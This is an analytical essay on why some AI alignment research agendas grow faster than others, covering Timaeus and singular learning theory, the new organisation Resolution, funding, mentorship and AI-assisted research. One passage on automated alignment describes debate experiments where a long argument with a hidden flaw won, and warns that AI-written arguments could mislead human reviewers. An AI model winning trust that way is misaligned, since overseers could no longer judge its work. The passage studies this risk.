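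Later contributors were more often new. Six of the 12 papers from 2025 have a first-named author who was not among the 19, and seven of the ten people credited with version 2.0 of the software were not among them either. None of the Melbourne seven is credited, but the package is based on earlier joint work, so the credits may understate their contribution.

Timaeus also wanted to bring in established scientists, because it thought the field was short of senior researchers and mentors. In 2023 it helped organise the Berkeley meeting, a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford. The Oxford conference brought academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and ended with two days on open problems for senior researchers. Hoogland and his colleagues also gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

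Later events covered more of alignment theory. They included ILIAD in 2024, ODYSSEY in 2025 and a six-week programme for mathematicians in Sydney at the end of 2025. Timaeus explained that many mathematicians want to help but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". In 2026 Timaeus announced fellowships for tenured academics who want to contribute while keeping their posts.

Nobody has counted how many senior scientists stayed after these events. Murfet is the clearest case of an established academic changing careers. As a professor, he could train doctoral students for several years without using Timaeus's money. If nobody replaces him in that role, the agenda may gain a research director but train fewer theorists.

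### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Someone deciding whether to join also has to believe that the theory is useful. Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the Berkeley meeting, argued that the theory's supporters had oversold it. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) concentrates on why neural networks do well on data they haven't seen. A large network could fit its training data in many ways that would fail on new examples, yet training usually finds one that works.

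Supporters had suggested that SLT explains this. With enough data, an ideal Bayesian learner favours regions where λ is low, and a low λ seems to mean a simple solution. Skalse objected that it need not mean a simple function. One can design a curve-fitting program so that a complicated curve has more redundant parameter settings, and a lower λ, than a simple one. The program would select the complicated curve and make bad predictions. To explain why real networks work, one must also show that their architecture gives simple functions a low λ. Skalse thought this was probably true, but that assuming it made the rest of SLT unnecessary for the explanation.

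Murfet wasn't sure that Skalse's example worked, but agreed that such programs could exist. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can ever generalise well, but agreed that existing results were "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He said that people at the Berkeley meeting had believed otherwise, and that Skalse's criticism of how supporters had presented the theory was fair.

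Liam Carroll, who had written one of the introductions that Skalse criticised, defended its bold title. He replied that hardly anyone had heard of SLT at the time, so it made sense to get people's attention first and explain the details later. This probably helped recruitment, but people who join because of an exaggerated promise may leave when they find out it was exaggerated, which would lower the conversion rate.

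The two sides agreed more than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Murfet said the theory's main value was in understanding sudden changes during training, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there. One remaining objection is that Watanabe's results describe what happens as the amount of data approaches infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the errors could be enormous for a real network with finite data.

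Experimenters can respond to such doubts without waiting for a proof. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to perform well on new ones. *Here's a quick interesting-seeming devinterp result* reports that λ closely followed the network's performance on new examples, and anyone can repeat the experiment from a public notebook. This doesn't settle Skalse's objection, because a number can track generalisation without explaining it. But a recruit can test in an afternoon whether the measurement is useful, whereas David Matolcsi had to work through proofs to reach a view on infra-Bayesianism.

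Some theorists outside the agenda were also impressed. Kosoy, reviewing *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), called the agenda "one of the most interesting extant".

### A few theorists and many users

Hoogland told Filan that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory while Timaeus concentrated on applications. This division of labor best explains how an agenda with such rare mathematics could hire so quickly. Most of Timaeus's recruits needed PyTorch and some research experience. SLT therefore shows that rare mathematics doesn't always keep an agenda small, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the toolkit recruits need limits how fast an agenda can grow.

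The number of theorists can still limit growth. Suppose one theorist can supply new tools and questions to four users. An agenda with five theorists can then grow quickly until it has 20 users. After that it grows only as fast as it adds theorists, unless some users learn to lead projects. Timaeus was short of people who could set research directions when it had six staff, but it has since been willing to hire leads without deep knowledge of SLT. If these leads succeed, users will be able to train other users.

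Neither infra-Bayesianism nor agent foundations seems to have an equivalent of devinterp. An infra-Bayesian equivalent might be a program that learns by Kosoy's rules, which engineers could compare with standard methods, perhaps by having each bet against an opponent who can predict its choices. But λ is a property of networks that already exist, whereas researchers would first have to build an infra-Bayesian agent. Making one that could handle problems large enough to interest engineers would itself be difficult research.

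Agent foundations is further from having tools engineers can use, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. The closest equivalent would be a measure of agency or goal-directedness that someone could estimate from a trained network, with a proof of what the number means.

SLT also began without its tool. Watanabe defined the original learning coefficient in 2001 and published a related way to estimate model complexity in 2013, ten years before Lau and colleagues adapted it to large networks. Their paper had five authors, two at the University of Melbourne, one at Monash University and two at Timaeus, so the project could draw on people who knew the theory and people who could run the experiments. Kosoy's group of three would find it harder to spare anyone for a similar project.

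## Whether money and AI assistance can replace trainees

Timaeus grew quickly once it had money, although its work depends on rare mathematics. In June 2026, its leaders and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to expand alignment theory as a whole in the same way, but on a much larger scale. It aims to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, and plans to hire experienced people and use AI heavily rather than train many newcomers. If this works, an agenda with a rare toolkit could grow without waiting for its own mentees to finish training.

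### A large organisation for theory

Resolution launched under the name Sequent. Clark described its plan in *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets", which include singular learning theory, heuristic arguments, agent foundations and scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, leads the organisation, and its six other founders include Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland.

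Resolution said in its launch post that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. The headcounts support this. MIRI's research team reached about 20 people in early 2020, and many of them were engineers. ARC had four full-time-equivalent staff in McAleese's 2025 count.

Resolution gave several reasons for wanting to be big. Researchers in separate groups might exchange ideas twice a year, which is too slow if superintelligence is a few years away. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with groups that have weak security, and good security is expensive for a group of five. A large organisation can also raise more money for computing.

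In July, after six weeks of discussions, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compared with the $142,000 Timaeus had started with. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring success and computing needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant yet.

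The pay has changed as well. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists a salary of $236,000 to $930,000 a year, while Timaeus was offering its scientists and engineers $80,000 to $200,000 that spring. Paying 60 people $346,000 each, the salary for the second-lowest grade, would cost about $21 million a year. The guaranteed money could cover those salaries for five years if Resolution spent nothing on computing.

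Resolution doesn't seem to have published its current headcount. Timaeus had about 20 staff in the spring, so if most of them moved there, Resolution was halfway to the lower end of its target before hiring anyone else.

### Who is new to alignment

All seven founders already worked on alignment at Timaeus or the AI Security Institute, so they add nobody to the field.

The same is true of its agent foundations team. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists five members: Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant used to work at MIRI, and the team plans to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old group. Its projects include a theory of how minds form concepts, a study of when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

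McAleese counted six FTE in agent foundations outside Kosoy's group in 2025. Adding this team would nearly double the count in a year, to 11, but most of the increase would come from giving existing researchers a shared employer. His method counts people at organisations, and Demski was already doing this research. A shared employer could still help the agenda, because people with secure jobs are more likely to stay and can take on juniors later.

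There are some signs that real newcomers are entering the field. Irving told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he wanted to hire very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, including people new to alignment. Under the philosophy advertisement, applicants who haven't worked on alignment can instead explain clearly why they are switching to it. Another new nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), has founders from cryptography and other fields. They hope to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secrecy.

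Before Resolution, Irving's team tried to bring in academics through the Alignment Project. UK AISI announced the project's first 60 grant recipients but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Irving described UK AISI's approach as a bet on field-building and Resolution's as "pivoting more to the machines".

### Hiring without training

Resolution plans to hire researchers at a range of levels, but not people so early in their careers that they need substantial mentorship. It acknowledges that it will be competing for experienced researchers who could found new teams, and that a shortage of these people already makes it hard for funders to spend their money. It also says that any loss of opportunities for juniors would be unwelcome, since automation should make new ideas more valuable.

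The growth equation shows when those drawbacks would appear. Suppose alignment theory as a whole has 100 mentors and has been growing steadily at the rate implied by the values from the earlier illustrative case: s·f = 0.5, a four-year training lag and 10% of mentors leaving each year. If every organisation then stops taking mentees, people already in training will keep becoming mentors for four years, and after that there will be no new mentors.

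| From now on, the field | Mentors after 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps training and hires no outsiders | 138 | 504 |
| Stops training and hires no outsiders | 138 | 105 |
| Stops training and hires one trained outsider a year for every five mentors | 190 | 595 |

After two years, the field has lost nothing by stopping training. The people who would have started this year wouldn't be ready yet, and their mentors have had more time for research. After ten years, the field has about a fifth of the mentors it would otherwise have had. An organisation judged on a two-year target will therefore see the benefits of this policy long before the harm.

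The third row shows that money can replace training if enough suitable outsiders exist. Over the ten years, the field would hire about 700 people who could mentor on arrival. Thousands of mathematicians and physicists might learn to work on heuristic arguments, so hiring 700 is conceivable there, although few could mentor on their first day. Hiring 700 is impossible for infra-Bayesianism. Hires from other alignment groups don't count towards the 700, because they leave vacancies in those groups.

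Resolution's actual policy is less extreme than the second row. Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later, and senior philosophers at Resolution may supervise junior ones. Demski and other staff also mentor at MATS. MATS's *David Demitri Africa* lists a Resolution scientist who works on evaluations and interpretability. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a founder's stream for people who want to do field-building or operations, where one suggested project is to launch or revamp a fellowship at Resolution. So the organisation contributes to training, while MATS handles most of the administration.

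Irving's forecasts also make the policy more reasonable. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, so people who start a four-year apprenticeship now would finish too late. But he also said it could take ten years, and that he hoped it would, in which case the lost trainees would matter a great deal.

### Why theory might suit automation

Irving's main reason for betting on AI is that a computer can check a proof. Models improve fastest at tasks where a program can check their answers. Much of alignment is vague, but once a researcher has modeled a problem mathematically, proving something about it is such a task. He therefore thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments.

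In the launch post, Resolution argues that proofs are also a good way to filter out false progress. If thousands of AI agents each propose a research direction, a few human supervisors can't read everything they produce. An encouraging experiment might depend on one model or one lucky choice of settings, while a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so Resolution says "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Its researchers would still run experiments, because their mathematical models will be much simpler than real AI systems and a correct theorem is no use if the model is bad.

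Irving hopes people will look for good definitions while AI generates conjectures, proves them or finds counterexamples, and runs numerical tests. He thinks the right definitions may need only fairly shallow mathematics, since so few people have looked for them. If so, a mathematician with a talent for definitions could contribute without years of preparation. This is plausible for a new topic, but less so for agent foundations, where capable people have been looking for the right definitions for more than a decade.

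### Learning, proving and experimenting

AI could shorten the training lag by helping newcomers learn the mathematics faster. A newcomer to infra-Bayesianism who gets lost in the topology can now ask a language model for examples until a definition makes sense, without taking up Kosoy's time. Nobody seems to have measured how much this speeds up training in alignment theory.

A rough calculation suggests that saving mentors' time would speed growth more than saving learners' time. Suppose a trainee spends two of the four years learning mathematics, and AI halves that time. The lag falls to three years and the doubling time from 4.3 years to 3.7. If mentors also spend half their supervision time on mathematical questions, and AI answers all those questions instead, each mentor can take twice as many mentees and the doubling time falls to 2.3 years. This assumes that enough people apply and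 that the same fraction of them become mentors.

The evidence that AI can prove theorems is much better. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day after finding the proof, OpenAI had it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a central hypothesis of complexity theory.

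These problems were far harder than most lemmas in an alignment paper, so proving lemmas is unlikely to remain a major obstacle for anyone with access to such models. Theoretical agendas with well-defined open problems now have the most to gain. A model could start immediately on Kosoy's lists of open problems. ARC's work on heuristic arguments also produces conjectures in complexity theory, and Resolution points out that people or methods from elsewhere might settle them. Agent foundations has fewer such problems to give a model.

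Proof checking can also save a mentor from reading a beginner's argument line by line, but only if the proof is in a form that a computer can check. In *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the Xena Project found checkable code for about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean is good at catching.

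AI can also do much of the experimental work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover only tasks that someone had already decided were worth doing.

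*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when they have to make more of those decisions. The researchers gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

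Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge answers that differ from their own too harshly. The study also dates from July, and OpenAI's figures show how much can change in seven months. Still, the weakness it found is the one the launch post would lead us to expect. Resolution writes that people learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that models don't yet know this as well as the best researchers do. John Wentworth was talking about the same kind of judgement when he guessed that newcomers need about five years to reach a useful idea, so AI that is excellent at proofs might shorten those years only slightly.

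### Mistakes that a proof checker misses

Irving's former team has also published a case against relying on automation, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026). As Irving summarised the argument in his interview, a company that makes a mistake while building a more capable model usually gets a weak model, notices and tries again. A mistake in alignment may not show until a model is powerful enough to do serious harm, when there may be no second attempt. Researchers can automate many experiments on today's models and still learn little about how a superintelligent one would behave.

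Someone therefore has to judge whether an experiment or a mathematical model captures the future danger, and nothing checks that judgement automatically. AI could make the problem worse by producing persuasive arguments faster than people can assess them. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate, so the honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong. An AI-written argument that some definition matters to real systems could mislead readers in the same way, even if every theorem in it were correct.

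This weakens the claim that theory is easier to automate, but it applies at least as strongly to experiments, since someone also has to decide what they show. Theorists have one check that experimenters don't. Resolution accepts that both checks together may not be enough, and says it is "not confident that automation will work in time". Gillen is unsure how much AI will help agent foundations in particular, and his team joined Resolution partly to find out.

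### Senior people gain more than juniors

Hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 reported something similar about code. Experienced engineers could see when AI-written code was badly designed and tell the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and someone had to rewrite the code later. Interviewees expected demand for juniors who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people have to meet.

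If the same is true of theory, AI will increase what each experienced researcher can do while giving them less reason to take on mentees. A doctoral student often starts by proving a small lemma that the supervisor needs, and begins to learn why it matters. If a model can prove the lemma overnight, the supervisor spends time teaching and gets no research help in return, so s in the growth equation may fall even though each mentee needs less help. These interviews recorded impressions and predate most of the 2026 results. Better models may make fewer of the design mistakes that juniors miss.

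AI assistance also costs money. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, sixty people at Resolution would use $36 million of AI a year on top of their salaries, and the guaranteed $108 million would cover both for less than two years. This helps explain why part of the grant depends on computing needs. Kosoy's group of three would spend $1.8 million a year, compared with the $123,000 in public funding that Arb Research recorded for the agenda for 2023–24.

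A small group could get a lot done with much less, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models. But independent groups may not qualify, and OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model it hadn't released. So AI could make up for a shortage of trainees mainly in agendas that already have money.

### The same help for empirical agendas

AI also makes the agendas with ordinary toolkits easier to join. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the engineering, which is much of what a newcomer to interpretability or evaluations has to learn. A physicist who once needed a course in machine-learning engineering can now have a model write the code and concentrate on interpreting the results.

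Anthropic is already recruiting such people. It says its fellowship, which pairs engineers and researchers with mentors at the company, has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. In November 2026 the company was also accepting applications for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers. Residents need no background in machine learning and are paid at an annual rate of $350,000–500,000 for placements of six weeks to six months. Anthropic explained that as models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other fields often have these skills.

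Resolution wants many of the same people for the same reason. A mathematician who might once have found interpretability too much like software engineering can now choose between the two. Resolution's salaries are competitive with the residency's, but it says it can't match the shares AI companies offer.

Whether AI narrows the gap in size between agendas depends on how much training time it saves each one. Suppose a theoretical agenda has a four-year lag and no trained outsiders to hire, while an empirical one has a one-year lag and hires one outsider a year for every five mentors. Both have s·f = 0.5 and lose 10% of their mentors a year. If they start at the same size, the empirical agenda will be 14 times as large as the theoretical one after ten years. If AI halves the lag for both, both grow faster, but the empirical agenda ends up 15 times as large. If AI instead cuts only the theoretical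 agenda's lag, to one year, the empirical agenda ends up about four times as large, entirely because it can hire outsiders.

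## Explanations other than the toolkit

The growth equation shows how a difficult toolkit could slow an agenda's growth. But an agenda can also grow because AI companies want its results, or shrink because its leaders lose faith in it, and neither cause depends much on how long the mathematics takes to learn.

### Jobs and money

AI companies need people who can test their models and examine their internals, and they pay far more than universities. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Such jobs raise the conversion rate f in the growth equation for the agendas that companies hire for, but lower it for other agendas, whose trainees leave for better-paid work.

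If demand from companies drives growth, an agenda should shrink when a company loses interest, even if its toolkit is no harder to learn than before. That seems to have happened to weak-to-strong generalization after OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up. Mechanistic interpretability may be a second case, since the publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on it.

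Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing researchers into the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." But those researchers could meet the demand because they already knew how to work with language models. The same demand would have brought few people into infra-Bayesianism within a year, so demand has more effect where the pool of potential recruits is large.

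Companies may also prefer agendas that fit their own goals. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and consults two safety researchers. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, and the other's views leave some room for racing. The company adopts a version of the second researcher's views. This kind of selection would favour agendas that study the systems companies are already building, whatever mathematics those agendas use.

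Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown by agenda. The amounts below cover different periods, and some come from a single funder, so they show only roughly the differences between agendas.

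| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and benchmarks, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | About $19 million | 2024 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, publicly announced | More than $10 million | 2023–24 |
| Redwood Research, which works mainly on AI control | More than $70 million | Two years, announced by 2026 |
| Resolution | $160 million | Announced in 2026 |
| Timaeus, publicly announced | $700,050 | 2023–24 |
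| Learning-theoretic agenda, publicly announced | $123,000 | 2023–24 |

The evaluations figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), which found that 68% of $28 million in recorded technical safety grants went to evaluations. The Redwood figure is from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Interpretability also has its own funding calls. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes one from Schmidt Sciences that offered $300,000 to $1 million per grant for detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. One such grant would have been several times the learning-theoretic agenda's public funding for 2023–24.

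Theory also has some dedicated funding, mostly in smaller amounts. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, announced four alignment projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, with $165,000 for the first year. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave eight of them a total of $132,000, according to Manifund. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but a shortage of willing people did not limit that round.

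A small agenda can also lose money for reasons unrelated to its research. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk, withdrew a grant recommendation to Wentworth because it objected to his public statements. Losing one researcher's grant would have little effect on interpretability, but natural abstractions depends heavily on Wentworth.

MIRI is the best evidence that funding doesn't fully explain how fast agendas grow. In 2020, it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other donors. It expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, or about $370,000 for each of its roughly 20 researchers, including support staff and the cost of moving people during the pandemic. When MIRI, the largest employer in agent foundations, turned away from research in 2024, it still had enough in reserve for two years (MIRI (2024)).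 According to Longterm Wiki (2026), it spent at least $5.4 million every year from 2019 to 2023, so its reserves were probably more than $10 million.

Growth also attracts funding. A funder can't give $70 million to a group of three, and an agenda with many experienced researchers has more proposals to fund. Evaluations and interpretability therefore receive large sums partly because many researchers already work on them.

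### Problems that show progress quickly

Wentworth's main explanation is that researchers drift towards problems where they can show progress. He compares the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He gives the example of two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress, and his funders agree, so he stays, although his results may do nothing to solve the hard part of alignment.

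Differences in how many people give up each year add up quickly. Suppose one group works on a hard problem and another works on an easier one with the same toolkit. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second leave each year, then after three years 13 of every 100 people remain on the hard problem and 51 on the easier one.

This explanation predicts that agendas with slow results will stay small even if many people know the mathematics. ARC fits this prediction, since it has stayed very small even though its mathematics is fairly common. SLT has rarer mathematics but faster experiments, and Timaeus, which works on SLT, grew quickly. In these two cases, the speed of results predicts growth better than the rarity of the mathematics does.

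However, fast results are not enough to make an agenda grow quickly. Training language models to describe their own internal workings should also produce fast results with standard tools, but that agenda is still small.

Some replies to Wentworth's post support his account of the incentives. A junior researcher wrote that almost everyone at that stage spends too long chasing papers, and that short grants, which require visible progress, had kept them doing it longer. Another had worked on the hard problems alone and without funding for months at a time, and burned out each time. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that longer grants might help theoretical agendas as much as simpler mathematics would.

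Other commenters questioned whether the problems Wentworth calls easy are the wrong ones to work on. Leo Gao compared his criticism to that of some language researchers, who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of understanding language. Those networks then led to enormous progress. Gao agreed that most alignment work is poor, but said the same was true of AI research in general, which had still advanced very quickly. A later reviewer, whose comments appear with *The Field of AI Alignment*, called much of what Wentworth criticised "correct prioritization by tractability".

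*Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the case for experiments more strongly, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably be the same. It therefore expresses doubt that ARC's heuristic arguments will succeed. If most talented newcomers agree, they may avoid theory because they expect it to fail, and easier mathematics would not change their minds.

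Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One commenter pointed out that most theorists must therefore be wrong, and that people who persist with a hard problem may spend years on something irrelevant. If Alice was working on an irrelevant problem, she was right to leave. Another commenter thought she may have given up too soon, because the known objections to her approach don't come close to proving that it can't work.

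In his reply to Gao, Wentworth accepts that most work in any field is poor, but objects that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. He exempts interpretability from this criticism, and would consider it plausibly on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. So even a critic of popular alignment work takes the largest agenda with an ordinary toolkit seriously, and people may be joining it partly because it is promising.

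### Researchers who start their own agendas

Nate Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large needs far more than a quarter of the time to finish. In his experience, a newcomer with enough vision to lead research nearly always takes a new direction. Paul Christiano's work doesn't speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and Wentworth's doesn't speed up either of theirs. Soares thought a good partner and practical support might double a leading researcher's speed. He had tried several ways to get people with enough vision to lead research to do so in the same direction, and all had failed.

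In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares ties an agenda's growth to the type of work it involves. Observing how current AI systems behave is easy to divide among many people. Work that needs a good theory is harder to divide, because one person may have to finish an idea before anyone else can build on it. In the worst case, progress has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

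Soares was writing about the speed of progress, and an agenda can add people without getting faster. But his argument also applies to headcount, because if the best trainees leave to start their own agendas, f is low even when they learn the whole toolkit and stay in alignment. We would then expect theory to consist of many tiny agendas, which is mostly the case.

MIRI's review of 2020 offers some evidence, because it shows that a shared employer and plenty of money had not brought researchers together on one agenda. The two pieces of public work that MIRI picked out as especially interesting were infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. MIRI supported both, and they remained separate frameworks. Three other researchers who listed their highlights had worked on three further sets of problems.

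Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda fits this explanation less well. It has more open problems than people to work on them, and Soares himself mentioned Appel's work with Kosoy as an exception. The agenda therefore seems easy enough to divide among more researchers, so its small size needs another explanation.

Researchers may also fail to build on each other's work partly out of habit. One commenter observed that academic journals require researchers to build on earlier work, while LessWrong gives them more credit for inventing a new framework. Interpretability has grown large despite having some of the same habit. Language researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods.

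Even if researchers can't speed each other up, it can still be useful to have more of them exploring separate paths. Soares illustrated his worry with a simple model in which every path leads to a solution after 30 years of study, so that extra people save no time at all. The result changes if the paths differ in length. Suppose each one takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. A single path takes 30 years on average, but the shortest of n paths takes an average of

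10 + 40/(n + 1) years.

With ten paths, this is about 14 years. Extra paths are useful even if most of them fail. If each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

Soares accepted that different lengths would help, but expected the gain to be modest. The calculation is probably too optimistic, because researchers who read the same forum and share assumptions are likely to fail together. It also assumes that all ten people start at once and are good enough to finish. Still, it gives funders a reason to support many small theoretical agendas and to worry less when none becomes large.

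### MIRI's secrecy and changes of direction

An agenda can also stay small because its leaders are not trying to make it grow. In 2018, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default. Nate Soares argued that an insight into alignment might help others build more powerful AI, and that nobody could reliably predict when it would. He said researchers had been holding back ideas for fear of what might follow from them, and reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. He also thought the work was too unfinished to be much use to outsiders, and compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

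MIRI also decided against trying to build up the field. Soares wrote that it was "simply and only aiming to directly make research progress", and that explaining results was a secondary priority. He expected MIRI to lose recruits, scientific feedback and some donations, and wrote, "We expect these costs to be substantial." He thought MIRI could accept these losses because money was less of a problem than it had been.

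MIRI's published work did not attract many more people than its private work, as it should have if secrecy were the main obstacle. Infra-Bayesianism was public but stayed very small, while the private engineering programme helped MIRI nearly double its research team. Secrecy did more damage later, because MIRI put off explaining its ideas until they were ready, and the programme failed before then.

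MIRI attributed its 2020 decision partly to a lack of time. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that it was better to abandon slow projects than persist with them. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main focus, though some staff wanted to rescue it.

By 2024, MIRI had lost hope in technical research more generally. It announced that "policy and communications will be a higher priority for MIRI than research" (MIRI, 2024). It now thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. One person at MIRI disagreed in the same announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term and that it should hire more people to run experiments.

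These decisions were bad for agent foundations whatever its toolkit. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI concentrated on building communities interested in existential risk. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved to the engineering programme in 2017. Agent foundations was MIRI's first priority for only about four years, the same length as the training lag in the slower illustrative cases for the growth equation. With that lag, people who started training in 2013 would have been ready to mentor just as MIRI changed its priority.

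MIRI's pessimism may also have discouraged people elsewhere. Replying to Wentworth, Kosoy wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Someone who believed MIRI's forecasts had little reason to spend years learning the mathematics. Kosoy's explanation is plausible, but nobody has surveyed people who considered agent foundations and decided against it.

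ARC's leader, Paul Christiano, also left to work on AI safety for the American government, and Jacob Hilton ran ARC until Christiano returned in 2026. Christiano's absence could help explain why an agenda that uses fairly common mathematics remained so small, though Hilton's team kept producing results.

A specialized toolkit can make an organization's decision to cut research more damaging. If Google DeepMind does less interpretability research, its staff can use the same skills at Anthropic, Goodfire or a university. When MIRI stopped its research, people in agent foundations had few other places to work.

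### Comparing the agendas

The table lists these explanations alongside the toolkit, with MIRI's engineering programme as a separate case. The entries for money and speed are judgements, and the growth figures come from sources with different ways of counting people.

| Agenda | Mathematics | Software | Money | Speed of results | Openness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Common | Standard Python | High | Days or weeks | Public tools, some private results | Over 100 people in 2024 and 2025 |
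| Mechanistic interpretability | Common | Standard Python | High | Days or weeks | Mostly public | About 80 in 2023, 100–200 in 2025 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Common | Standard Python | High until 2024 | Weeks | Mostly public | 10–50 in 2024, 2–20 in 2025 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Uncommon | Formal verification tools | High | Months or years | Mostly public | 10–50 in 2024, 10–100 in 2025 |
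| Heuristic arguments | Fairly common | Ordinary numerical code | Unclear | Months or years | Mostly public | 1–10 in 2024 and 2025 |
| Singular learning theory | Rare | Standard Python | Low in 2023, high by 2026 | Weeks for experiments | Mostly public | Timaeus: 4 in 2023, about 20 in 2026 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Very rare | Almost none | Low | Months or years | Public | 2 in 2023, 3 in 2025 |
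| Agent foundations | Uncommon | Almost none | High at MIRI, low elsewhere until 2026 | Years | Partly private from 2018 | 12 in 2020, 8 in 2025, both including Kosoy's group |
| MIRI's engineering programme | Type theory | Haskell | High | Years | Private | Research team grew from 11 to 20, then the programme ended |

Nine cases are too few to separate these causes. Even if each of the five possible causes in the table were rated only as favourable or unfavourable, there would be 32 combinations, most of them without an example. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. Evaluations and interpretability have common mathematics, standard software, plenty of money and fast results, and any one of these could account for their size.

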